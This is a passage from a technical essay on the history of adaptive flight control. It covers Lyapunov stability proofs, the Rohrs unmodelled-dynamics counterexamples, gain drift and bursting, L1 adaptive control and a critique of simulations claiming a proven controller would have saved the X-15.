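then gives V′ = −e² − e′², and the system is stable for every adaptation rate and every bounded command. The trouble is in measuring e′. Differentiating a signal amplifies its fast components, so a ripple of one unit at four cycles per second becomes a ripple of 25 units per second. Lindorff and Carroll note that noise may rule differentiators out.

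The controller can do without the derivatives if the plant is strictly positive real. A stable system has this property if its response to a sine wave of any frequency is less than a quarter of a cycle out of step with the input, and if it also meets a technical condition at very high frequencies. The product of input and output is then positive on average, so the error has the right sign for correcting the gain. The Kalman–Yakubovich lemma, published in the early 1960s, guarantees that a strictly positive real linear plant has a Lyapunov function V that works with a law using only the output error.

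The plant 1/(s + 1) passes the test because its lag approaches a quarter of a cycle for fast inputs but never reaches it. The plant 1/(s² + s + 1) fails because its lag reaches a quarter of a cycle when the input has a period of 6.3 seconds, and approaches half a cycle for faster inputs. The term 2e′ in the law above adds the lead it needs to pass.

No choice of V could prove that the simple law θ′ = −geu is always stable for this plant. With a constant command and k = 1, the law behaves exactly as the MIT rule does once the model has settled, so oscillations grow when gu² exceeds 1. When gu² equals 1, their period is 6.3 seconds, which is also the period at which the plant's lag reaches a quarter of a cycle.

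The relative degree of these plants is the number of integrations between the control and the output. It is 1 for 1/(s + 1) and 2 for 1/(s² + s + 1). A plant with a relative degree of 2 or more is never strictly positive real. This excluded many practical systems, because an actuator between the controller and the aircraft normally adds at least one integration.

### From the first designs to a general proof

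Lindorff and Carroll trace the first Lyapunov design to E. R. Rang, whose memorandum *Adaptive Controllers Derived by Stability Considerations* is dated 9 May 1962. Rang worked for Minneapolis-Honeywell, the maker of the MH-96. In September 1965 Butchart and Shackcloth presented the approach at a symposium in Teddington, England.

Patrick Parks of the University of Southampton extended their work the following July. In *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, Parks (1966) attributed the MIT rule's popularity to its being ready-made, and noted that certain inputs could make even quite simple systems unstable under it. Parks redesigned several adaptive loops that other engineers had built on the rule. Some of the new laws needed derivatives of the error, but Parks used Kalman's version of the lemma to show that a law adjusting a single gain could avoid them if the plant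 was positive real.

For the next eight years, much of the effort went into getting rid of the derivatives. Monopoli and Gilbart used filters to reduce their number. In 1974 Monopoli proposed the augmented error as a way to remove them altogether.

The idea deals directly with the lag that had defeated the MIT rule. Write W[u] for the output of 1/(s² + s + 1) when its input is u. The tracking error is then kW[pu], which depends on past values of the gain as well as the present one. The controller, however, has a record of its own past gains. It can calculate

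ξ = θW[u] − W[θu]

which compares the response that the present gain would have produced, had it always been in force, with the response to the gains that the controller actually used. Adding kξ to the tracking error gives kpW[u], which depends only on the present parameter error. As k is unknown, the controller uses an estimate κ and adapts that too. The augmented error is

ε = e + κξ

The controller adjusts θ in proportion to −εW[u] and κ in proportion to −εξ, dividing both by 1 + W[u]² + ξ² so that large signals do not speed up the adaptation. A Lyapunov function made only of the errors in θ and κ then never increases, and the adaptation law requires no derivatives.

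This still did not prove that the aircraft would be stable. In the laws derived above, the adjustable gain multiplies only the pilot's command, outside any feedback loop, so a bounded gain means a bounded output. Most adaptive controllers also adjust feedback gains, like θ₂ in Åström's example, and then the plant's signals might grow without limit while the parameters stay bounded. Hovakimyan and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a plant and the controller's prediction of it both grow without limit at the same rate, so the difference between them stays small.

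In *Adaptive Control of Single-Input, Single-Output Linear Systems* (1978), Feuer and Morse called Parks's stability analysis incomplete and limited to a relative degree of 1, and wrote that Monopoli's stability arguments contained errors and did not support the main claim. They then presented what they believed was the first adaptive controller with a proof of global stability for a reasonably large class of linear plants. Åström's timeline lists the paper under "counterexamples", although its main result is a working design. The controller's equations were considerably more complicated for relative degrees above 1, and the search for simpler designs continued. In *Stable Discrete Adaptive Control*, Narendra and Lin called proving the stability of the whole loop probably the most important problem in the subject.

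Several groups solved the stability problem at almost the same time. Åström lists Egardt in 1979 and, in 1980, Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines; Narendra; and Morse. *Stable adaptive controller design, part II* (Narendra, Lin and Valavani, 1980) kept a structure close to Monopoli's but added a feedback term, which ensured that the squared rate of change of the parameters has a finite total over all time. The adaptation must then die down in the long run, so the system comes to resemble one with fixed settings, and this limits how fast its signals can grow. Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines worked in discrete time, which suits digital computers because they take samples at intervals.

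### What the proofs assumed

The proofs of about 1980 share most of their assumptions, and some are hard to satisfy. Feuer and Morse state the first four assumptions in the table. Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, gives a very similar list for the theorem of Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines, with a known time delay in place of the relative degree.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
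| The designer knows in which direction the control acts | With the wrong sign, the law drives the gain away from its correct value |
| The designer knows an upper limit on the plant's order, the number of first-order equations that describe it | The controller must have enough adjustable parameters to match the model |
| The designer knows the relative degree exactly | The model must not demand a quicker response than the plant can give |
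| The plant has stable zeros | The controller cancels the zeros, and cancelling an unstable one makes the control signal grow without limit |
| The plant's parameters are constant | Otherwise the correct settings move while the law is approaching them |
| The equations are linear and complete, without noise or disturbances | Otherwise the unwanted terms in V′ no longer cancel exactly |

The condition on zeros excludes some ordinary aircraft responses. When a pilot raises the nose with a tail surface, the force on the tail pushes the aircraft down slightly before it starts to climb. A plant that first moves the wrong way like this has an unstable zero, so the proofs do not cover a controller that regulates height with the tail alone, though they can cover one that regulates pitch rate.

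Feuer and Morse conceded that the requirement to know the order and relative degree "may appear somewhat severe". They showed that their approach could not avoid this requirement, but left open whether another approach might. In *Stability and Convergence of Adaptive Control Algorithms* (1980), Valavani stated that the new results covered only deterministic systems, which have no random disturbances. Lindorff had shown by 1972 that a disturbance could make the adaptive gains grow without limit even while the tracking error stayed bounded.

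With the MIT rule, a designer had to worry about every command the pilot might give. The stability proofs behind the methods of 1980 removed that worry for bounded commands, but the designer had to be sure of the plant's structure.

### Did the crash cause the turn to proofs?

Histories of adaptive control often place the X-15 crash just before the field developed its theory. Both sets of Åström's slides describe a "brave era" in which engineers went from an idea to a flight test with hardly any analysis. They cite the crash as that era's example of disaster and date the emergence of adaptive theory to 1970–1980. Hovakimyan and colleagues say that the crash confirms this view of the period. Neither source says that the accident drove engineers to look for proofs, though a reader could easily infer it from this order of events.

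The X-15 crash is unlikely to have prompted the use of stability proofs in adaptive control, because that work began earlier. The MH-96's manufacturer issued Rang's memorandum five and a half years before the crash, and less than five months after the controller first flew. Butchart and Shackcloth's paper preceded the crash by 26 months, and Parks's by 16. Parks gave the MIT rule's possible instability as a reason for the new method. The crash could not have added evidence of that instability, because the MH-96 did not use the MIT rule.

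The accident might still have sped up work that had already begun, but the publications of the following decade do not mention it as a motive. Lindorff and Carroll's 1972 survey, which NASA funded, never mentions the X-15. *Adaptive Control of Multivariable Systems* (Lindorff, 1969), also written under a NASA grant, starts from Parks's design and examines whether it works for plants with several inputs. *Design of Model Reference Adaptive Control Systems Using Liapunov Theory* (Lowe, 1969), a doctoral thesis from the same autumn, justifies adaptation by the designer's incomplete knowledge of the system. Feuer and Morse, who had Air Force funding, wanted controllers for processes that run at several operating points. In the Soviet Union, Vladimir Yakubovich was working independently on the same stability problem and published papers in 1968 and 1972.

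Dydek and colleagues come closest to a causal claim, writing that "sobering lessons" about the trade-off between stability and performance diverted the field towards stable designs. They write this soon after their account of the crash, but they do not name the crash as the source of those lessons, and they were writing four decades later. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, also date significant progress from the early 1970s, and credit it to digital computers, feedback from early applications and new theory.

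Some retellings get the accident wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about their order of events. In a set of slides, Hovakimyan labels the crash "First Flight Test in 1967" and attributes it to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". However, the MH-96 had been flying since 1961, and its gain changer did not come from a stability proof. The slides also date Lyapunov-based design to the 1970s, which makes it look like a response to the crash. Åström wrote in 2020 slides that the controller did not raise its gain fast enough. That fits the slow recovery of the gains after the electrical noise, but during the break-up the pitch gain was stuck at its maximum.

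## Did the proofs hold outside their assumptions?

The proofs of about 1980 required the designer to know the plant's relative degree exactly, which nobody does for a real machine. Actuators, sensors and flexible structures add unmodelled dynamics, which are fast behaviour that the designer's equations leave out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) reported in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that such behaviour could make the new controllers unstable. Lena Valavani had co-written one of the stability proofs two years earlier.

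*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) corrected errors in some of the group's first simulations and concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. The 1985 journal version was milder and allowed the algorithms to be used where a backup controller or other "safety net" could guarantee stability.

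### A plant with a neglected fast part

The designer in the example believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), or

y′ = −y + 2v

where v is the control signal. The reference model is y_m′ = −3y_m + 3u, where u is the command, and the controller sets v = θ₁u − θ₂y. The correct gains are θ₁ = 1.5 and θ₂ = 1. The adaptive law is

θ₁′ = −eu,  θ₂′ = ey

and for this plant the proof takes two lines. With V = e²/2 + (θ₁ − 1.5)² + (θ₂ − 1)², the unwanted terms cancel and V′ = −3e².

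The real plant also contains a fast part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). It doesn't change the steady output, it is well damped, and a slow signal passes through it with a delay of only 0.13 seconds. A designer could reasonably leave it out. With fixed gains it does almost no harm, because the full system has the characteristic equation

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458θ₂ = 0

and the Routh–Hurwitz test gives stability for every feedback gain from zero up to about 17. The intended gain is 1, so an ordinary fixed-gain controller would have had a seventeenfold margin.

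Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at θ₁ = 1.14 and θ₂ = 0.65. (They write the feedback gain with the opposite sign.) These are good values, since the slowest part of the full system then responds at a rate of 3.02 per second, almost exactly the model's 3. The command was

u = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t

and within 20 seconds of simulated time the system was violently unstable.

The frequency matters because the full system lags by exactly half a cycle at ω = 16.1 radians per second (ω² = 259), or about 2.6 cycles per second. (The paper's figures are correct, except that the numerator of its closed-loop formula should be 522, not 527, which doesn't affect the lag.) At this frequency the output swings by only 0.13 each way, in the opposite direction to the command. The model's output swings by 0.34 and lags by less than a quarter of a cycle. The error therefore opposes the command on average.

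In the designer's equations, an error that opposes the command means θ₁ is too low, so the law raises it, at first by about 0.18 per second. But in the real plant a higher θ₁ makes the output swing further in the wrong direction, so the error opposes the command even more and θ₁ keeps rising. The output and the gains grow roughly in proportion to time until a signal returns from one trip around the adjusting loop larger than it started, and then they grow very fast. The group's linear approximation of the system, which treats the errors as small, still predicted stability when this happened.

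They trace the trouble to a feature shared by all the algorithms they studied. The adaptive law multiplies the error by another signal and adds up the product over time. If the error is a sin(ωt + φ) and the other signal contains c sin ωt, their product has a constant part, ½ac cos φ, and its running total grows without limit. This does no harm under the original proofs' assumptions, because a strictly positive real plant stays stable however large the gain around it becomes. The neglected fast dynamics destroy that property. Kokotovic and colleagues also point out that even small "parasitic" lags can remove strict positive realness, so a proof that depends on it isn't robust.

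### Was the command unfair?

The test command is easy to object to because its oscillating part is six times as large as its constant part and is at exactly the worst frequency. The group chose the large amplitude so that the failure would appear in a reasonable simulation time. When they used a slower sine wave, 0.3 + 2 sin 8t, they saw no instability. They accepted that limits on the command could prevent this kind of failure.

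Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, gave a different explanation. Åström argued that the controller must have persistent excitation in the right range of frequencies, and that the gains on which it settles depend on the frequency of the command. For a pure sine wave, one can calculate the two gains that make the full plant match the model exactly:

| Frequency (radians per second) | θ₁ | θ₂ |
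|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 2.17 |
| 8 | 1.28 | 5.11 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 10.0 |
| 16.1 | 0 | 17.0 |

At low frequencies these gains are close to the designer's 1.5 and 1. At 16.1 radians per second, the only matching pair is a command gain of zero and a feedback gain at the border of instability. So a controller with plenty of data can still learn dangerous settings if the data come from frequencies where its equations are wrong.

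That supports Åström's emphasis on frequency, but it also limits how much excitation can help. Rohrs and colleagues pointed out that their destabilizing sine wave already met the usual test of sufficient excitation. They wrote that an adaptive system with enough excitation does tolerate some modelling error, but that the amount may be extremely small. Åström granted that a designer can't always choose the command. He summed up his advice as "don't fit a model to bad data" and suggested that the controller monitor its data and, when they are poor, either add a test signal or switch adaptation off.

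### Drift under a constant disturbance

The group's other simulations used a constant command and a small disturbance that affected the measured output, so the objection about unrealistic commands does not apply to them. A disturbance of 0.5 sin 16.1t quickly made the system unstable. With 0.5 sin 8t, the output seemed to settle, but the feedback gain drifted for several minutes until the loop became unstable. The group found no disturbance frequency that the controllers could withstand.

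Their simplest case has a command of zero and a constant disturbance of d = 3, as a faulty sensor might produce. The controller sees z = y + 3 and tries to bring it to zero. If θ₂ changes slowly, z is close to d/(1 + 2θ₂). Since z is also the error, the adaptive law becomes

θ₂′ = z² = d²/(1 + 2θ₂)²

which is always positive, so the gain can only rise. It follows that (1 + 2θ₂)³ grows by 6d² every second. For d = 3 that is 54 per second, and θ₂ goes from 0.65 to the limit of 17 in about 800 seconds. This agrees with the simulation, which ran for 1,120 seconds and ended in instability.

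During those 800 seconds, the error falls from 1.3 to less than 0.09. An engineer watching only the output would see the controller slowly improve until it began to oscillate.

A smaller disturbance delays the failure but does not prevent it. The time to failure is inversely proportional to d², so failure would take about 22 hours with a disturbance of 0.3. A slower drift does not always take longer to cause instability, because the border may also be lower. When the group replaced the fast part with a poorly damped one, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), the border fell from a feedback gain of 17 to about 4.4. A disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t then made the system unstable about as soon as 0.5 sin 8t had before.

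A constant command of any size lets the gains drift in the same way. As in Åström's two-gain example, it cannot determine both gains. Any pair on the line θ₁ = θ₂ + 0.5 gives the correct steady output, so a disturbance can push both gains along that line. For this reason, Åström's *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) gives persistent excitation a major role in such failures. The gains would also drift in the designer's simple plant, but the loop would stay stable at any positive feedback gain. The instability requires both the disturbance and the neglected fast dynamics.

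Kokotovic and colleagues call this slow instability a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. It also differs from the MH-96's failure on the X-15, where the gain rose because the gain changer could not detect an oscillation. Here the gain rises because no setting can remove the error.

### Bursting

Drift does not always destroy the system. Once the loop becomes unstable, it oscillates, and the oscillation provides the varied data that the controller had lacked. The adaptive law may then bring the gains back to safe values. The oscillation stops, the gains begin to drift again, and after another long calm there is another burst. Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) describes this behaviour in several widely used algorithms. Espana and Praly (1993) report that Anderson suggested it results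 from commands that are not persistently exciting.

*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) shows that a better algorithm of the same general kind would not avoid the problem. Suppose a plant multiplies its input by a gain of 1, and an algorithm estimates this gain from measurements. For a long time the input is only 0.01, and a disturbance adds 0.05 to the output, so the measured output is 0.06. An undisturbed plant with a gain of 6 would produce the same measurements, so any algorithm that learns correctly from clean data must settle on 6. The prediction error is then zero, but if the input jumps to 1, the prediction is off by about 5.

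Reducing the disturbance doesn't reduce the burst. With a disturbance a tenth as large, an input of 0.001 produces the same wrong estimate. Tsakalis proves that in the worst case the size of the burst depends on the size of the input and on how far wrong the estimate is allowed to be, even as the disturbance shrinks towards zero. A slow change in the plant can also cause a burst, even with no disturbance. While the input is zero, the plant's gain can change without affecting the data, so the error appears only when the next input arrives.

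### Changes to the adaptive law

Engineers could seldom rely on an aircraft's commands to provide enough excitation, so many of them changed the adaptive law instead. The constant disturbance of 3 shows how these changes work, because it adds one term to the derivative of V:

V′ = −3e² + ed

V falls while the error is larger than 1, because the first term is larger, and rises when the error is between 0 and 1. The original law keeps adapting in that range, so it pushes θ₂ past its correct value of 1.

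A *dead zone* stops adaptation when the error is small. For the simple plant, if the designer knows that a steady disturbance never exceeds 3, a threshold of 1 lets the controller's gains change only while V is falling, whatever the command, so they cannot drift. *Leakage* pulls the gains towards zero or a prior guess, for instance by changing the law to θ₂′ = ez − 0.1θ₂, so that a small, persistent error can no longer accumulate without limit. *Projection* keeps each gain inside a range the designer chose in advance. *Normalization*, which also helped the MIT rule, here divides the adaptation rate by 1 + z².

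The results below assume that the disturbance builds up gradually:

| Adaptive law | Feedback gain θ₂ | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes 17 after about 800 seconds | Falls below 0.09, then the loop is unstable |
| Normalization only | Passes 17 after about 815 seconds | Falls below 0.09, then the loop is unstable |
| Dead zone of 1 | Stops at 1 | 1 |
| Leakage of 0.1 | Settles at 2.5 | 0.5 |
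| Projection, upper limit 5 | Stops at 5 | 0.27 |

The dead zone happens to stop the gain at its correct value, but the controller then allows an error of 1 for as long as the disturbance lasts. It allows errors of that size even without a disturbance, so a designer who is cautious about the disturbance sacrifices accuracy. The guarantee also depends on the assumed limit of 3. According to Tsakalis, dead zones suppress bursts only if the plant's parameters are constant, and an aircraft's parameters vary.

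Leakage requires no limit on the disturbance, but it can pull the gains away from their correct values. With a constant command of 2, no disturbance, and gains that start at their correct values, there is no error to oppose the leak. It pulls both gains down the line θ₁ = θ₂ + 0.5 until they are as small as possible, at θ₁ = 0.25 and θ₂ = −0.25. The steady output is still within 1% of the model's, but the system now responds at a rate of 0.5 per second instead of 3, which the pilot would notice the next time he moved the stick. A leak towards a good prior guess does less damage, and Narendra and Annaswamy proposed making the leak proportional to the size of the error, so that it fades when tracking is good.

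Projection has no such side effect while the gains stay within their range. But the designer must know a range that contains the correct gain and is safe throughout, and knowing that it is safe requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out. An upper limit of 5 works for the original fast part, but it is above the stability limit of 4.4 for the poorly damped one, so the drift would still end in instability. A narrower range also reduces the worst burst, because it limits the error in the estimate.

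Normalization alone does almost nothing to stop the drift, because the drift happens while the signals are small. It slows adaptation when signals are large, which keeps the adaptation from exciting the neglected dynamics but also slows learning in a large upset. Designers therefore combine it with one of the other changes.

According to Tsakalis, modified laws of this kind keep all signals bounded without any condition on excitation, despite bounded disturbances and some unmodelled dynamics. But the guarantees mostly concern the average size of the error, so short bursts of large error can still occur. Tsakalis considered bursting one of the main remaining obstacles to reliable adaptive control.

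Designers of fixed-gain controllers also want a margin, which is how much extra lag or gain the loop can take before it becomes unstable. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, says that practically meaningful margins for adaptive systems were still an open problem decades after the theory of robust adaptation began. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues offer a solution that uses projection, which stops a gain when it reaches the edge of its range. The system then behaves like a linear one, so ordinary stability analysis applies. Their result covers linear plants with constant parameters, and the controller must be able to measure every state in the designer's model.

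Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, treats the MIT rule, bursting and Rohrs's example as failures with known explanations and remedies. Anderson describes Rohrs's example as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, which it did not do, but also says that practitioners' distrust had been warranted. That seems fair, because the remedies work but each requires some knowledge of the disturbance or the neglected dynamics that the original proofs had seemed to make unnecessary.

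### L1 adaptive control

All these remedies limit the adaptation. Naira Hovakimyan, Chengyu Cao and their collaborators instead proposed L1 adaptive control, which adapts as fast as the computer allows and filters the control signal before it reaches the actuators.

The L1 adaptive controller contains a predictor, which is a running simulation of the plant. A fast adaptive law estimates whatever the designer's equations miss and keeps adjusting the estimate so that the prediction matches the measurements. A low-pass filter removes the fast components of this estimate before the controller subtracts it from the actuator command. The name comes from the L1 norm, a measure of the largest output a system can give for an input of limited size. The proof requires the filter to make one such norm small enough for the known bounds on the uncertainty.

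The University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* says that this arrangement separates adaptation from robustness. It claims that the designer can calculate error bounds beforehand that hold during transients as well as in the long run, and that the loop can tolerate some fixed amount of extra delay however fast it adapts. The 1980 proofs guaranteed neither. The page also acknowledges that there is no settled way to choose the best filter, and that for some systems whose states the controller cannot all measure, the design is difficult or the bounds are very conservative.

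Critics replied that little adaptation is left. Suppose that the plant is y′ = −y + 2(v + d), where d is an unknown disturbance, and that the controller should hold y at zero. If the adaptation is extremely fast, the estimate of d is simply whatever makes the equation true:

d̂ = (y′ + y)/2 − v

A first-order filter with a cutoff frequency c gives v′ = −c(v + d̂). Substituting the estimate leaves

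v′ = −(c/2)(y′ + y)

or, after integrating, v = −(c/2)(y + ∫y dt), plus a constant that depends on how the controller starts. This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the commonest controller in industry, with fixed gains. Ortega and Panteley, in *L1–"Adaptive" Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*, make a more general claim. They say that the L1 design coincides with a PI controller plus a disturbance that dies away, and cannot stabilize a plant that the PI controller cannot. The title of a companion paper, *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–"Adaptive" Control* (2014), states their conclusion.

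Ioannou, Annaswamy, Narendra and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, compared the design with standard adaptive control on a simple plant whose states the controller could measure. They found that the filter worsened the bounds on both performance and robustness. They also argued that very fast adaptation can cause numerical problems and make the system less robust to unmodelled dynamics, the opposite of what the designers claim. The University of Illinois group called the paper's claims wrong and published a point-by-point rebuttal, along with a reply to Ortega and Panteley.

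The two sides agree about the PI controller more than their tone suggests. The *Q&A* itself derives a simple L1 controller from a PI controller, by adding the filter and replacing the ordinary error with the prediction error. It says that the benefit is fast compensation for changing uncertainties, with bounds known in advance. A designer may well value those bounds. But in the example above the robustness comes from the filter, and the filter has to suit the neglected dynamics. If that plant also contains Rohrs's original fast part, the characteristic equation becomes

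s³ + 30s² + 229s + 229c = 0

and the loop is stable only if c is below 30 radians per second. Adapting faster does not raise that limit, and the designer has to know roughly where it is. L1 control avoids the drift of the 1980s at least partly because, when its adaptation is very fast, it behaves like a well-chosen fixed controller.

### Guarantees for a controller that learns a model

All the controllers so far adjust a few numbers in equations that the designer wrote. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes an aircraft that builds its own aerodynamic model in flight, as part of NASA's Learn-to-Fly project. The computer uses flight data to choose both the terms and the coefficients of the model, and periodically sends a new version to the controller. Early versions may be very poor, so an L1 controller is meant to keep the aircraft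 flying by compensating for the difference between the latest model and the real aircraft.

Every update changes the response that the controller aims for, and this can cause instability even if each version is stable on its own. The proof therefore uses a different Lyapunov function for each model. A switch may raise the value of the function by a factor of up to μ, and between switches the value falls at a rate of at least λ. The increases cannot accumulate if the controller always waits longer than

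(ln μ)/λ

before it accepts another model. If μ is 2 and λ is 1 per second, for example, it must wait more than 0.7 seconds.

With this waiting time and a suitable filter, Snyder and colleagues derive bounds on how far the aircraft's motion can depart from that of an ideal system in which the uncertainties are known exactly. The bounds hold from the start, before the model is accurate. But the designer must know limits on the uncertain parameters and disturbances, and the controller must measure all the states. The proof also assumes a fixed number of states, so it does not cover neglected fast dynamics like Rohrs's, although the group cites L1 control's tolerance of delay as some protection.

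These bounds apply to the aircraft's flight and do not show that the learned model is correct. The model still needs varied data, so the aircraft adds small test movements to its control surfaces. In simulation, Snyder and colleagues found that a controller that rejected disturbances too well made the aircraft's behaviour harder to identify, because it also suppressed the motion used to learn the model.

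## Would a controller with a stability proof have saved the X-15?

Zachary Dydek and Anuradha Annaswamy of MIT and Eugene Lavretsky of Boeing tried to answer this question by simulation. They modeled the X-15 with its MH-96 controller, introduced a fault, and then repeated the flight with a controller based on a Lyapunov proof. The simulated aircraft was lost with the MH-96 but completed the flight with the new controller. Dydek's 2007 master's thesis, *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, concluded that with modern controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely, "without a single exception". Dydek and colleagues repeated this claim in their 2008 paper. The simulations don't support such a strong claim, mainly because the fault differed from the one Adams faced and the simulated tail had no rate limit.

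### The simulated X-15

The model covers the aircraft's movement and rotation in all three dimensions. Its aerodynamic figures vary with Mach number and angle of attack, and come from flight records, wind tunnel tests and theory. The simulated aircraft has an engine, left and right tail surfaces and a rudder, but no reaction controls. The surfaces can move 30 degrees each way.

An automatic controller replaces the pilot, adjusting thrust and pitch to follow the speeds and altitudes of a typical high-altitude mission. The reconstructed MH-96 runs beneath it and keeps its gain between fixed limits, where the gain can fall quickly but rises more slowly. Dydek left out the notch filter because the simulated structure cannot vibrate. A constant multiplier replaces the servo, whose oscillation guided the real gain changer.

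The band-pass filter in the reconstruction is

G(s) = s / (s² + 0.1s + π²)

The filter passes an oscillation at the F-101's four cycles per second about 250 times more weakly than one at its centre frequency of 0.5 cycles per second, so the simulated gain changer probably works quite differently from Honeywell's. The reconstruction still flew the mission well when nothing was wrong, with height errors generally below 1% of the maximum height and speed errors below 3% of the maximum speed.

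### The fault and its effects

Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript in a NASA history because, they wrote, no recorded flight data from the crash were available. Recordings did survive, and Barshi and colleagues later plotted the MH-96's gains from the flight. Dydek's team modeled the electrical disturbance as a permanent 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the simulation.

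| Flight 3-65 | Simulation |
|---|---|
| Adams rocked the wings too far | No excessive rocking |
| The nose drifted and was 15° to the right at the peak | The heading drifts after the fault and stays around 15° from 120 to 200 seconds |
| The aircraft spun | It rolls rapidly and spirals downwards |
| It came out of the spin | It never recovers |
| The tail went into a limit cycle at its rate limit | The signal that sets the gain oscillates during the dive |
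| The aircraft broke up under vertical and sideways loads | Large accelerations appear in both directions |

The simulation resembles Adams's flight less than the table suggests. The simulated nose drifts because one side of the tail is stronger than the other, whereas Adams's drifted because the rockets that should have stopped it were off. Neither the thesis nor the paper gives evidence for the 80% figure, so the match at 15 degrees may partly result from the choice of fault.

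The simulation also lacks the wing rocking and the spin recovery, and both omissions matter. The simulated pilot follows only a speed and a height, so nothing in the set-up as described would make it rock the wings. Dydek and colleagues say the recovery is missing because Adams used spin-recovery techniques beyond their controller's scope. But the real limit cycle began only after the spin had ended. The simulated aircraft never reached that point, so its oscillation cannot be the same event.

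### The replacement controller

The new design starts with a conventional controller. Dydek and colleagues chose ten points along the planned path and approximated the aircraft's motion at each with linear equations. For each point, they calculated the feedback gains that best balance keeping errors small against keeping control movements small. The controller uses pitch, roll and yaw rates, as the MH-96 did, and adds angle of attack and sideslip. It also accumulates lateral errors over time, so its correction grows for as long as a drift continues.

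The reference model is the response that these baseline gains would give with healthy actuators. If the real response differs, an adaptive law adds a correction

δ_ad = θₓᵀx + θ_d

where x is the list of measured and accumulated quantities, θₓ is a set of adjustable gains and θ_d is an adjustable constant. When these parameters together exceed a preset size, an extra term pulls them back.

The law also needs to allow for a surface at the end of its travel. Suppose the plant is y′ = −y + v, where v cannot exceed 30 degrees, and the model is y_m′ = −y_m + u. The controller demands v = θu, and the correct gain is 1. If u is 40, the surface stops at 30, the output settles at 30 and the model settles at 40. The error e is −10, so the basic Lyapunov law

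θ′ = −geu

raises the gain by 400g every second, although the gain was already correct. A higher gain only increases a demand that the surface cannot meet.

To prevent this, the controller calculates how much of the error comes from the missing deflection:

e_Δ′ = −e_Δ + (v_actual − v_demanded)

In the example, e_Δ also settles at −10. The law adapts the gain using e − e_Δ, which is then zero, so the gain stops changing. Using the corrected error restores the usual Lyapunov argument, but only for that error, and the proof can hold while the aircraft is still 10 units away from its model.

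With the 80% fault, the new controller followed the planned path about as well as without the fault, though the control surfaces were at or near their limits for long periods.

### Would it have worked on Adams's flight?

This adaptive law is designed to correct a constant loss of control effectiveness. The electrical noise in 1967 was a different problem, because it disarmed the rockets without damaging the tail, and it stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. Dydek tested the new controller with damaged surfaces, a flexing structure and time delays, but not with noisy signals. The controller would also have needed accurate sideslip readings, and the X-15's nose sensor was unreliable near peak altitude.

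Replacing the MH-96 might still have prevented the spin, because a controller with many adjustable parameters has no single gain to use as a switch for the rockets. But a fixed-gain controller with separately armed rockets would have had the same advantage, without any adaptation or proof.

The most serious omission is the rate limit. The real tail took 0.77 seconds to move 20 degrees during the final oscillation. Dydek gave the simulated tail actuators a natural frequency of 90 cycles per second, which lets them complete the same movement in about a hundredth of a second. (If the 90 was meant to be in radians per second, the movement takes about six hundredths.) NASA's 1971 report, one of the sources the group used to reconstruct the MH-96, included the real rate limit.

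Dydek's own tests suggest this would have mattered. The tests put the aircraft at 60,000 feet and Mach 2.6, close to its highest dynamic pressure, and added delay at its input and output until an aggressive manoeuvre failed. The controller tolerated at most a few tens of milliseconds at each point. The X-15's rate limit could delay a large tail oscillation by about 300 milliseconds, although a rate limit isn't equivalent to a fixed delay.

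For a linear aircraft, the proof covers any partial loss of effectiveness at any adaptation rate, but Dydek acknowledged that the nonlinear aircraft "does not retain this quality". In the same series of tests, the adaptive controller tolerated much larger losses in the full nonlinear simulation than the baseline gains alone, but it still failed when the losses were severe.

In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky proved that all signals in the complete design stay bounded, but their proof also requires the commands to vary slowly enough. The 2008 analysis also approximates the aircraft near its planned path, and a Mach 5 spin is far from any of the ten points on that path.

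It also isn't clear that adaptation saved the simulated X-15. Dydek and colleagues credit the extra measurements, the allowance for actuator limits and the well-designed baseline controller, and count the proof as an additional advantage. They did not simulate the faulty aircraft on the same path with the baseline gains alone, so their comparison with the MH-96 cannot separate these effects. Feedback on the accumulated lateral errors might have corrected much of the drift without adaptation.

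No version of the controller addresses Adams's misreading of his display. A stability proof can show that an aircraft will follow its commands safely, but not that the commands are right. The simulated pilot is programmed to follow the planned path, whereas Adams was turning the nose away from it with manually controlled rockets that bypassed the MH-96.

Only 65 of the 199 X-15 flights used the MH-96, and the simulations covered one path with one fault. No flight controller can be expected to make every flight go "safely, without incident." A controller could not, for example, have restored the cabin pressure that Adams lost on an earlier flight.

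Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky returned to the subject in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), which won an IEEE Control Systems Society award in 2011. The abstract is more cautious, in that it discusses how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash and doesn't repeat the claim about every flight. It describes a gain-scheduled design that accommodates "actuator magnitude saturation", meaning limits on travel, but mentions neither rate limits nor reaction controls, so the design as described there doesn't resolve the main objection.

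### Limits on speed as well as travel

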